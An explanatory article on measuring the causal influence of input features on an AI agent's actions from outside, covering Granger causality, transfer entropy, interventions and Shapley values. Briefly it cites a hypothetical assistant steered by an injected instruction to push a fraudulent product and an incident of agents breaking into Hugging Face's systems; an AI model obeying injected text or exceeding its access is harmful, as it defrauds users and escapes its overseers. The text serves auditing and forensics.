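# Measuring the causal influence of features on an agent's actions without reference to its architecture

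## Agents, features and the difference between predicting and causing an action

Measuring the causal influence of features on an agent's actions means finding out which parts of the information reaching an artificial agent make a difference to what it does. Some methods need only a record of the agent's inputs and outputs, or the chance to supply new inputs, and don't use its weights, gradients or network architecture. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) traces this approach to the beginnings of electronic circuit theory and to cybernetics, the mid-20th-century science of control and communication, whose founders stressed that one has to manipulate a device to learn its mechanism.

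An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. For example, a program that moves a figure through a maze receives a picture of the figure's surroundings at each step and picks a direction. A language model that can search the web, edit files and send messages is also an agent. Its observations are the user's requests and the results its tools return, and its actions are replies and tool calls. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, given everything it has received so far. The policy may be random, meaning that it assigns a probability to each available action, so the same input can lead to different actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one run, written o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on.

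A feature is any property of the agent's input that someone can describe, such as the brightness of a patch of pixels, the colour of a floor, or the presence of a deadline in a prompt. The analyst chooses the features, and they need not match anything inside the agent. For example, the analyst can ask about words even though a network may compute with long lists of numbers that represent them. Déletang and colleagues point out that an analyst who wants to set features freely should choose ones that are logically independent. "The number of apples in view" and "at least one apple in view" are not independent, because setting the number to zero makes the second feature false.

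A temporal feature is the sequence of past and present values of one feature, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ. The gap to the car in front is a feature, and its history over the last five seconds is a temporal feature. The distinction matters for agents with memory, such as a driving program that may brake at a gap of twenty metres if the gap has been shrinking but keep its speed if the gap has been steady. The present value alone would explain this program's behaviour badly.

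### Reasons for staying outside

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the outside experts who test leading models before release often have no access to the models' internals and can only send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Any further access is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

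An analyst with a system's full set of weights would still face two difficulties. Déletang and colleagues observe that designers who know a system's architecture, learning algorithm and training data still cannot generally predict its behaviour from them. And what an analyst learns from one architecture may not carry over to the next. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for model-agnostic methods, which treat the system as a black box and need only its inputs and outputs. Such a method fits a simple model to the system's outputs, perturbs the inputs and observes how the outputs change, or does both. Because the method does not refer to the system's internals, its results have the same meaning for a decision tree as for a neural network, and a developer who replaces one with the other can keep the same kind of explanation. *Interpretable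 Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) notes that an analyst can therefore run several different models on the same problem and check whether their interpretations agree.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators choose inputs they consider relevant, and that choice biases their conclusions. A flexible system may also use one feature in different ways depending on the others, as Ribeiro and colleagues concede. For example, the word "bad" counts against a film in most reviews but in its favour after "not". A measured influence therefore holds for the situations in which it was measured, and how far it extends beyond them has to be established separately.

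### Logs, queries and simulators

An outsider may hold very different means of investigation, and three levels of access matter for measuring influence.

An analyst who has only logs can study the trajectories that the agent produced in normal use but cannot generate new ones. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the documents that the assistant retrieved and the record of its tool calls. A corrupted document, an injected instruction or an update to the model could each explain the change. Logs contain only the combinations of features that actually occurred, so if the corrupted document and the update arrived on the same morning, the analyst cannot separate their effects using the logs alone.

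With query access, the analyst can choose an input and observe the resulting action, for example by sending the same prompt with and without one sentence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that AI systems suit this procedure well because an auditor can give them the same case repeatedly, which is hardly possible with a firm's human recruiters. Repetition is also necessary when the policy is random. Some developers return the probability of each possible output, which Charnock and colleagues already count as limited access to the system's internals. Without those probabilities, the analyst has to estimate them from frequencies. A hundred repetitions of one query give an estimate of a probability near one half with a standard error of five percentage points, so detecting small influences takes many queries. The system must also stay the same throughout. Dehghantanha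 and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update a model silently, so queries sent in March and April may reach different models.

With a simulator that can be reset and altered, the analyst can also control the agent's surroundings. The analyst can rewind a run to any step, move a wall or swap an object, and let the agent and environment continue from there. A single altered query shows only the next action, while the simulator also shows everything that follows from it, including the new observations that a changed action brings about. This level of access is now disputed for language-model agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the non-profit evaluator METR asked that independent investigators of such incidents be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asked that they have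 complete transcripts or environments in which to reconstruct the incident (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

These levels are separate from the more familiar division into black-, grey- and white-box access, which Casper and colleagues define by how much of a system's interior an auditor can see. Moving from logs to queries to simulators lets an analyst set more variables, but even an analyst with a perfect simulator may see nothing of the interior.

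### The perception-action loop as a causal graph

Agent and environment influence each other in turn. The environment supplies an observation, the agent acts, and the action changes the environment. This is the perception-action loop, an idea that *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) follows back at least to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in 1920. Spread out over time, the loop becomes a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that it directly influences. Since no arrow points backward in time, the circle opens into a chain of repeated steps. Déletang and colleagues use four variables for each step t:

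| Variable | Arrows come from | In a maze game | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state Wₜ | Wₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁ | positions of walls, doors, rewards and the agent | files, web pages and accounts within reach of the tools |
| Observation Oₜ | Wₜ | the part of the maze in view | a user's message or a tool's output |
| Memory Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁ and Oₜ | the internal state that the network carries forward | the text of the session so far |
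| Action Aₜ | Mₜ | a step in one of four directions | a reply or a tool call |

Each missing arrow represents an assumption. No arrow leads directly from the world state to the action, so the world can affect the agent only through what the agent observes. There is also no arrow from an action to the agent's memory, though *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) includes one, because an agent that acts at random cannot infer from its earlier memory which action it took. A diagram of a language-model agent needs this arrow because the agent's replies become part of the text it reads next. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) combines updating memory and choosing an action into one step and does not specify how that step works, which suits an analyst who can observe neither process.

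A structural causal model turns such a graph into equations. Each variable becomes a function of its direct causes and of chance. For the loop the equations are

wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)  
oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)  
mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)  
aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

where ω stands for all the randomness in the system. The functions W and O describe the environment, and M and A together make up the policy. On a computer ω is the seed of the random-number generator, and fixing the seed fixes the whole trajectory. That is why a simulator can replay a run exactly and then replay it with one thing changed. Models of this general kind go back to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*.

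An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(Oₜ = o), introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means replacing the equation for Oₜ with the constant o and leaving every other equation unchanged. The agent then receives o whatever the state of the world, and its memory and action follow from o as usual. Query access allows interventions on observations, while a simulator also allows do(Wₜ = w), a change to the world itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way and need not involve human action. For example, a camera fault that blanks out frames at random would qualify.

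A confounder is a common cause of a feature and an action, which makes the two vary together. The world state is often a confounder. If a lamp lights up whenever a door unlocks, an agent that responds only to the door will appear to respond to the lamp. The agent's own memory, which is also in the graph, is a confounder that is easier to overlook. Suppose a maze agent decided some steps ago to take the left-hand corridor, which has green walls. Its memory led it into the corridor, where it now sees green walls, and the same memory keeps it moving forward. Green walls and forward steps occur together in every trajectory, yet painting the walls grey might not change the agent's actions. Because agents cause much of what they observe, their logs are harder to interpret than data such as weather readings.

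A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. A sign at the entrance of the maze can affect a turn ten steps later through the agent's memory, or through the world, if the sign made the agent walk along one wall and the wall then guides the turn. Comparing only runs in which a confounder had the same value removes a false impression of influence, but doing this with a mediator hides real influence. Among runs that end up with identical memories, for example, the sign will seem to have made no difference to the turn.

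### Prediction and intervention

The subject centres on two questions about a feature X and an action Aₜ. The prediction question is whether knowing X improves the prediction of Aₜ. To answer it, an analyst compares P(Aₜ | X, Z), the probability of the action given the feature and other information Z, with P(Aₜ | Z), the probability given Z alone. The improvement is the feature's predictive gain, which always depends on what Z contains. Granger causality, a definition from economics, bases a notion of cause on this comparison. The intervention question is whether changing X changes Aₜ. To answer it, the analyst compares P(Aₜ | do(X = x)) with P(Aₜ | do(X = x′)), the probabilities of the action when the feature is set to x and to x′. If the change removes the feature, the analyst also needs a removal rule, which specifies what replaces it.

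Pearl assigns these questions to different levels of a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives examples of the first two levels. What we can learn about a disease from a symptom is a question of seeing, and whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question of doing. Imagining concerns how a case with a known outcome would have turned out if something in it had been different. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), a question from a higher level cannot in general be reduced to a lower one. However, an analyst who knows enough about the causal graph can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone.

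Umbrellas can help predict whether a street is wet, even though they don't make it wet. Suppose that in a town it rains on 30 days out of 100. People carry open umbrellas on 27 of the rainy days and, for shade, on 7 of the 70 dry ones. Rain always wets the street, and a cleaning lorry wets it on one dry day in ten, whether or not people are carrying umbrellas. The street is then wet on about 81% of the days with umbrellas and about 14% of the days without. Someone who can see only the umbrellas can therefore predict whether the street is wet far better than someone who sees nothing.

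Now suppose the mayor orders everyone to open an umbrella every day. In the structural causal model, this replaces the equation for umbrellas with a constant. The equation for the street does not include umbrellas and stays the same, so the street is still wet on 37% of days. A ban on umbrellas would give the same result. Seeing umbrellas greatly improved the prediction, but intervening on them has no effect on the street, because rain is a confounder. If the person indoors could also see the rain, umbrellas would not improve the prediction either, because the street is wet on every rainy day and on a tenth of dry days, with or without umbrellas.

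A feature can also influence an action without helping to predict it. In a town where it rains every day, a record of the rain doesn't improve anyone's forecast of whether the street will be wet, although the street would dry if the rain stopped. Similarly, if every prompt in an agent's logs contained the same safety instruction, the instruction would have no predictive gain, but deleting it might still change what the agent does.

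## Theory of prediction: when a feature that helps predict an action may be called its cause

Economists often study two series that move together, such as prices and wages, but cannot rerun the economy to see which drives the other. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed to settle such questions by forecasting. He assumed that the future cannot cause the past and compared two predictions of the same series. One uses all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and the other uses all of it except the past of a second series. By his definition, the second series causes the first if leaving it out increases the variance of the prediction errors.

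The same comparison works for an agent. Let Aₜ be the agent's action at step t, X the feature's values up to and including step t, and Z the other information that the analyst uses, including the agent's earlier actions. The feature Granger-causes the action if

σ²(Aₜ | X, Z) < σ²(Aₜ | Z)

where σ² is the variance of the error that the best predictor makes. X includes the feature's present value because the agent receives an observation before it acts. Z includes the earlier actions because many agents are easy to predict from habit. A maze agent that has been walking straight will probably walk straight again, and a feature should get credit only for what it adds to that forecast.

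Granger called the appeal to all available information "completely unreal". To get something testable, he replaced it with a chosen set of time series and used the best linear predictor instead of the best possible one. A finding of Granger causality is therefore always relative to the information the analyst chose to include.

In practice the analyst fits two regressions, one with the feature's past and one without. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, give the standard measure, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

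F = ln(variance without X / variance with X)

If knowing the recent gap to the car in front reduces the error variance of a forecast of braking force from 4 to 3, then F = ln(4/3), or about 0.29. A useless feature would give F = 0 with unlimited data, but it usually gives slightly more with finite data, because adding coefficients to a regression never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate them. The analyst therefore scales F and compares it with the chi-squared distribution it would follow if the feature added nothing.

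Fitting the two regressions separately causes a further error. Even if the model with the feature needs only a few past steps, the model without it generally needs an unlimited number, because the distant past of the other series contains information about the missing feature. Limiting the number of steps therefore distorts the comparison. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, calculated the model without the feature from the model with it instead of fitting it separately. In 10,000 simulated runs of a system of three series, this substantially reduced both bias and variance at most series lengths.

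### Predictive gain in bits

Error variance suits a quantity such as braking force, but many agents choose from a menu of actions, such as turning left or calling a particular tool. Entropy measures uncertainty in both cases. For an action with probabilities p(a) it is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), which gives 1 bit for two equally likely actions and 0 bits for an action that is certain. H(A | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the analyst knows Z. The predictive gain of X is then the reduction in uncertainty that X brings on top of Z:

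I(Aₜ; X | Z) = H(Aₜ | Z) − H(Aₜ | X, Z)

This quantity is called conditional mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and the action are independent given Z.

If Z consists only of the agent's earlier actions, the gain is the transfer entropy from the feature to the action. *Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced transfer entropy to replace delayed mutual information, which compares one series with another's past but ignores the first series' own past. Two series with a common history then appear to exchange information when they do not. Schreiber compared the two measures on a row of simulated sites, each of which computed its next value from its own value and that of its neighbour on one side. The transfer entropy against the direction of influence stayed at zero for every strength of coupling, while the delayed mutual information was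 often positive in both directions. In the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with apnoea, he found more transfer from heart to breath than the reverse, but noted that both might be responding to a common external trigger.

The two approaches are equivalent for Gaussian variables. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, so the difference between two entropies is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variances. Granger's F is therefore exactly twice the transfer entropy when both use natural logarithms, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in 2009. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) gives the transfer entropy in bits as ½ log₂ of the variance ratio. For the braking example, this is ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits.

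For other distributions, a nonzero Granger measure still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can also detect relationships that a linear regression misses. To compute it, however, the analyst has to estimate whole probability distributions. A single on-off cue has 1,024 possible histories over ten steps, and most logs contain few examples of each. Simple estimates that bin the data often fail to converge to the right value, and their significance is harder to test than that of F.

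### Three small agents

The following agents choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Each cue they receive is on half the time, and no cue depends on earlier steps or on the agent. There are no confounders, and the past does not help predict the action.

The copying agent sees one cue and copies it 90% of the time. If the analyst doesn't see the cue, the two actions are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Seeing the cue reduces the uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the predictive gain is about 0.53 bits. Intervening to switch the cue on raises the probability of action 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, which confirms that the cue influences the action.

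The gain also depends on how often the cue is on. If it is on in only one step in a hundred, the same policy gives a gain of about 0.025 bits, even though switching the cue on has as large an effect as before. The gain is small because the analyst could already predict most actions without looking at the cue.

The two-signal agent receives the cue twice, as a lamp and a buzzer that always go on and off together, and again its action matches the cue 90% of the time. Each signal alone gives 0.53 bits, and so do both together. Neither adds anything once the other is known, so a Granger test that includes both signals would find no influence from either. The agent might be following the lamp, the buzzer or either one at random, and all three policies would produce the same log. If the buzzer disagreed with the lamp in one step out of a hundred and the agent followed the lamp, the lamp would add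 0.025 bits given the buzzer, while the buzzer would still add nothing given the lamp, and all the evidence would come from the steps where they disagreed.

Granger considered a similar case where two series are noisy readings of one hidden series that drives a third. He concluded that neither reading is a cause once the other is in the set. Strictly, this requires the two readings to be identical. If their noises are independent, the average of the two readings gives a better estimate of the hidden series than one alone. For example, if the hidden series and all the noises are independent Gaussians with variance 1, one reading gives 0.21 bits about the third series by itself, and still gives 0.08 bits when the other reading is already known.

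The exclusive-or agent sees two independent cues and chooses action 1 if exactly one of them is on. Knowing that the first cue is on leaves the action as uncertain as before, because the second cue may be on or off. Each cue alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the action. Together they determine the action and give 1 bit, so either cue adds the full bit once the analyst knows the other.

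| Predictive gain in bits | Cue 1 alone | Cue 2 alone | Cue 1 given cue 2 | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying agent (one cue) | 0.53 | – | – | 0.53 |
| Two-signal agent | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Exclusive-or agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Testing cues one at a time would find both signals of the two-signal agent and miss both cues of the exclusive-or agent. Testing each cue given the other would do the opposite.

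### From predictive gain to causation

According to *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), Granger's reasoning identifies causes under three assumptions: every influence takes some time, no unobserved common cause connects the variables, and the predictor extracts all the information that the past contains. The argument also needs the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, two general principles that connect causal graphs with statistics.

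**Instantaneous influence** often appears in data because the recording is too slow. In Granger's example, one series affects another one step later. If the data contain only every second step, the two seem to act on each other at the same moment, because the readings that would show their order are missing. Slow recording can also make a one-way influence look like feedback. An agent's full log avoids the problem because the observation at each step comes before the action, but a log that stores only every tenth frame doesn't.

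**Unobserved common causes** produce false positives. Granger warned that if the analyst leaves out a series that drives two others, one of those two may appear to cause the other. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning yields many links that do not exist.

Confounding is easier to control for in agents, because the world can influence an action only through what the agent observes. An analyst who controls for every observation and every earlier action therefore removes all confounding from the world. The agent's memory can still confound the result, as in the corridor with green walls. If a language model's memory is only the text of its session, a complete log contains it. But if a maze agent stores the result of a coin toss that decides which corridors it prefers, its earlier turns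 only partly reveal that result, so controlling for them removes only part of the false influence of the wall colour.

**An imperfect predictor** can miss an influence that exists or find one that doesn't. A linear regression finds no influence in the exclusive-or agent even when it includes both cues, because neither is correlated with the action. Makansi and colleagues make the same point about trained models, which may not have learned to use an influence that exists. If a predictor cannot recognise an unlocked door in the pixels, a lamp that lights up whenever the door unlocks will improve its forecasts and so seem to influence the action, though the lamp adds no information to the picture.

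Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, anything that isn't an effect of the variable gives no further information about it. This lets an analyst infer causation from predictive gain, because if Z contained all the action's direct causes and the feature were not one of them, the gain would be zero. The condition can fail when someone keeps only some of the trajectories. Suppose that half of all prompts mention a deadline and that an agent deletes a file in half of all sessions, regardless of deadlines. Users complain if there was a deadline, a deletion or both, and the company keeps only the sessions with complaints. In those sessions, the agent always deletes a file when the prompt has no deadline, but only half the time when it has one. Knowing whether there was a deadline therefore gives about a quarter of a bit of information about whether the agent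 deleted a file, even though neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

Faithfulness is the converse requirement that the data contain no independences except those the causal graph implies. It lets an analyst infer from zero gain that a feature has no direct influence. The two-signal agent violates it. If the agent follows the lamp, the graph has an arrow from lamp to action, yet the lamp and the action are independent given the buzzer. The exclusive-or agent also violates it, since each cue on its own is independent of the action although the graph does not imply this, but an analyst who includes both cues still finds the influence.

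Deterministic systems often violate faithfulness. According to *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015), the transfer entropy between two coupled oscillators falls to zero when they synchronise, because the past of one adds no information to the past of the other. The transfer entropy was also zero in Schreiber's row of sites at one coupling strength, where the sites settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Schreiber regarded this as correct, since no new information was moving along the row. But each site still computed its next value from its neighbour's, so changing the neighbour from outside would have changed the site.

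Even when all the conditions hold, Granger causality finds only direct causes relative to the information in Z. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* gives the example of a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects a third series. Once the model includes the history of Y, the mediator, X no longer helps predict the third series, just as the sign at the maze entrance seemed to make no difference among runs with identical memories.

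Choosing Z is therefore a compromise, because a confounder can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause if Z contains too little, and redundancy can hide a real cause if it contains too much. For example, the colour of a floor can't improve the prediction if Z still contains the pixels that show the floor. Removing those pixels doesn't help if the walls are still in Z and always have the same colour as the floor.

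Some of these conditions can be relaxed for particular kinds of system. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (Angelis, Quinzan et al., 2023) proves that Granger causality and direct causation coincide if the target is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and no potential cause acts on it instantaneously. The theorem allows hidden common causes among the potential causes, and it requires faithfulness only among the target and its direct causes. The noise assumption suits a continuous action, such as a steering angle, better than a choice among discrete options. The copying agent, for example, can err only upwards when the cue is off and only downwards when it is on, so its noise depends on the cue.

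### Information flow or predictability

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) argues that transfer entropy, despite its name, should not be interpreted as the amount of information that moves from one series to another. The paper reserves the word "flow" for information whose cause lies solely in the past of one series.

One of their examples amounts to an agent that switches to its other action whenever a cue is on and otherwise repeats its last action. The cue is on at random half the time. The transfer entropy from the cue to the action is 1 bit, which suggests that all the information in the action comes from the cue. Yet neither the cue nor the previous action helps predict the action on its own. By the same reasoning, we could attribute the whole bit to the previous action, given the cue. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the two jointly and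 that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to one of them. In their other example, which works like the exclusive-or agent, the transfer entropy from each cue to the action is 0 bits, although the action depends on both cues.

They trace both failures to a misreading of conditional mutual information. Conditioning on Z doesn't subtract the influence of Z, and it can even increase the information that two variables share. They explain this with the partial information decomposition, which divides what two inputs tell us about an output into four parts:

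I(X₁, X₂; A) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundant information that either input provides, U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second inputs, and S is the synergistic information that only the two together provide. The first input provides R + U₁ on its own and U₁ + S once the second is known, so conditioning on the second input removes R and adds S. The two-signal agent's 0.53 bits are all redundant, and the exclusive-or agent's 1 bit is all synergistic. For most agents, the measurable quantities give only three equations for these four unknowns, and James and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the unique part.

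Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, answer critics of Granger causality who wanted a measure that reflects the coefficients in a system's equations. They point out that converting metres to feet changes such coefficients but not the reduction in prediction error. They also defend giving a redundant variable a score of zero, because a series fully determined by the past of another has no independent influence to measure.

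The later paper by Barnett, Barrett and Seth distinguishes directed information flow, which Granger causality is supposed to measure, from the physical mechanism, which requires a model of the system's parts. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accept the distinction in principle but doubt that researchers maintain it in practice, because researchers have to interpret their results and tend to treat "directed information flow" as a mechanism.

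The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. James and colleagues don't object to using transfer entropy to measure how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, which is all its defenders need. The examples also don't show that it fails to detect influence when the analyst includes the right variables. In the switching agent, turning the cue on changes the action every time. The critique is a reason not to divide an action's bits among its causes. Barrett and Barnett's argument about redundant variables doesn't help an analyst determine whether the agent would act differently if the lamp went out.

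The size of a gain in prediction is a poor measure of causal strength, as the copying agent with the rare cue shows. *When Two Become One* recommends using transfer entropy only to test whether an influence exists, and Makansi and colleagues note that measuring strength requires randomising the feature instead of excluding it. In biology, *Decoding the causal drivers of spatial cellular topology* is similarly cautious, treating Granger-causal links as hypotheses to prioritise for experiments.

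### Neural networks as predictors

Neural networks can learn relationships that a linear regression misses, so they might come closer to the ideal predictor that the theory requires. These networks are the analyst's forecasting tools, separate from any network inside the agent. Earlier methods usually trained one network for each series, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero, and inferred the causal structure from the remaining weights.

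Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, tested whether a single network that forecasts all the series together learns their Granger-causal structure without such a penalty. After training, they masked the past of one series at the input and compared the network's errors with and without the mask. They repeated this many times, switching off random hidden units, to get a distribution of errors for both cases. They counted the masked series as a Granger cause of another if masking it clearly increased the errors in forecasting that other series.

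One test of this method used simulated data with 1,000 time steps and three known causal structures: a chain, a fork with one cause and two effects, and a collider with two causes and one effect. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when every true link ranks above every false one and 0.5 for guessing. The method scored 1.00 on the fork and the collider, and 0.88 on the chain with a standard deviation of 0.18 over three datasets. These systems are small and the data include every relevant series, so the results show how well the predictor works when the other assumptions hold by design.

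Results on a harder benchmark are much weaker. Angelis and colleagues compared methods on DREAM3, a set of five 100-gene networks, each with 46 recorded trajectories of only 21 time steps. The established neural methods scored between about 0.51 and 0.67. Their own method tests whether removing a series changes a statistic built to tolerate small errors in the fitted predictor. It scored between 0.54 and 0.70 and came first on three of the five networks. On the hardest networks, even the best methods did little better than guessing.

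An agent's log could be easier to analyze than gene data in one respect, because a developer can record millions of steps. More steps would improve the predictor and make small gains in prediction detectable. But if a lamp and a buzzer are always on together, more steps would not separate their effects, because none would show what the agent does when only one is on.

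## Theory of intervention: what it means to change or remove a feature

An artificial agent is an unusually good subject for causal study because the outside world can affect its actions only through its input. An analyst who sets the whole input, from the start of a run to the action in question, replaces every outside influence with a known value. Researchers in a medical trial can assign a drug at random, but they can't control the patients' diets, jobs and genes, which also affect their health. Chance events inside the agent, such as the coin toss that decides which corridors a maze agent prefers, still affect its actions, but they add noise rather than confounding because they no longer affect what the agent sees. If the agent also reads its own earlier replies, as a language model does, the analyst has to set those too.

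*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a fact about the world from the value entered into a program. A loan applicant's age and income may be related in complicated ways, but an analyst can change the age on the form and leave the income alone. The analyst doesn't need a causal graph of the world, because it is enough to know that the inputs cause the output.

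Setting the whole input shows how the agent responds to that input. To measure one feature's influence from such responses, the analyst still has to choose which features to vary, which values to give them, and what to hold fixed.

The exclusive-or agent shows why it matters what the analyst holds fixed. A common measure for an on-off feature is the average causal effect:

P(A = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(A = 1 | do(X = 0))

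The average causal effect for the copying agent is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the exclusive-or agent, it is 0 as long as the other cue keeps varying, 1 when the other cue stays off, and −1 when it stays on. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, reject the average causal effect as a general measure of causal strength because it misses influences of this kind.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues also distinguish factual influence, which weights a feature's values by how often they occur, from potential influence, which uses the mix of values that would have the largest effect. For the copying agent with the rare cue, these are 0.025 and 0.53 bits respectively. They prefer the factual measure, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. This reason matters less for an analyst who can query the agent, and rare inputs may be the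 ones the analyst is worried about.

### Removal rules

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that most trained models can't compute an output unless every input has a value, so an analyst needs a convention for withholding information from them. Suppose a driving program reads the gap to the car in front and whether that car's brake lights are on. The gap is five metres, the lights are on, and the program brakes. The analyst wants to remove the gap reading.

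| Removal rule | What the program receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the brake lights and no gap reading | many programs can't run without the reading |
| Fixed baseline | the brake lights and a standard gap, such as zero | the standard value is itself information |
| Independent draw | the brake lights and a gap from any recorded moment | the combination may be one that never occurs |
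| Conditional draw | the brake lights and a gap from a moment when the lights were on | the new gap still reflects the brake lights |

Deletion works best when the input is a list of varying length, such as the sentences in a prompt. Makansi and colleagues used it on networks that forecast the paths of pedestrians and basketball players. These networks represent a scene as a graph, so the researchers could remove a neighbour by cutting the edge between that neighbour and the person whose path the network is forecasting. To remove that person's own past movement, they replaced it with the track of someone standing still.

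A fixed baseline is easy to apply but can itself affect the agent's action. If the analyst replaces the gap with zero, the program will brake because its car appears to be touching the one in front. Makansi and colleagues similarly point out that grey or black patches in images still carry some signal.

An independent draw samples the new value from the feature's own distribution, regardless of the values of the remaining features. When the analyst removes several features, their new values can come from the same recorded moment or from different ones. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares both versions against default values and conditional draws.

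A conditional draw takes a feature's new value from cases that match on the remaining features. With many features, few or no recorded cases match exactly, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. *Explaining by Removing* approximated the results of conditional draws by training a second model to reproduce the original model's outputs from inputs with missing features.

### The Shapley value

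After choosing a removal rule, the analyst can measure v(S), the agent's average output when it keeps the features in any given set S and the rule replaces the rest. The effect of adding feature i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This effect depends on S, the same difficulty that predictive gain had with the exclusive-or and two-signal agents.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, averages over all the possibilities. For n features it is

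φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weights have a simple origin. If we add the features one by one in a random order, φᵢ is the average change when feature i arrives.

The exclusive-or agent chooses action 1 when the first cue is on and the second is off. With no cues kept, the average action is 0.5. Keeping either cue alone leaves it at 0.5, and keeping both raises it to 1. Each cue contributes nothing if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.25.

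Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
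- **Symmetry:** two features that always change v equally get equal scores.

All four axioms are about v, which depends on both the agent and the removal rule. A feature can therefore meet every condition for a nonzero score even if the agent ignores it.

### A cue that the agent ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum demonstrate this with a model that receives two identical inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁. Suppose the two-signal agent likewise copies the lamp without error and ignores the buzzer. Both signals are on, so the agent chooses action 1.

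| | Conditional draws | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average action, keeping neither signal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping only the lamp | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping only the buzzer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeping both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the lamp | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the buzzer | 0.25 | 0 |

The results differ because of the third row, where the analyst keeps the buzzer and replaces the lamp. If the new lamp value is drawn conditionally on the buzzer, it always matches the buzzer. The buzzer then appears to determine the action, because the removal rule has used it to restore the lamp. If the value is drawn independently, the lamp is on only half the time, whatever the buzzer does, so the analysis attributes no influence to the buzzer.

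Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum conclude that independent draws are the right rule, and they justify this with Pearl's do-operator. If an analyst sets the features in S and leaves the other inputs to vary as usual, the expected output is

E[A | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where f gives the agent's output and X_rest has its ordinary distribution. This is v(S) under independent draws. A conditional draw instead gives E[A | X_S = x_S], the best prediction from seeing those features. The dispute over removal rules is thus a form of the distinction between the intervention question and the prediction question.

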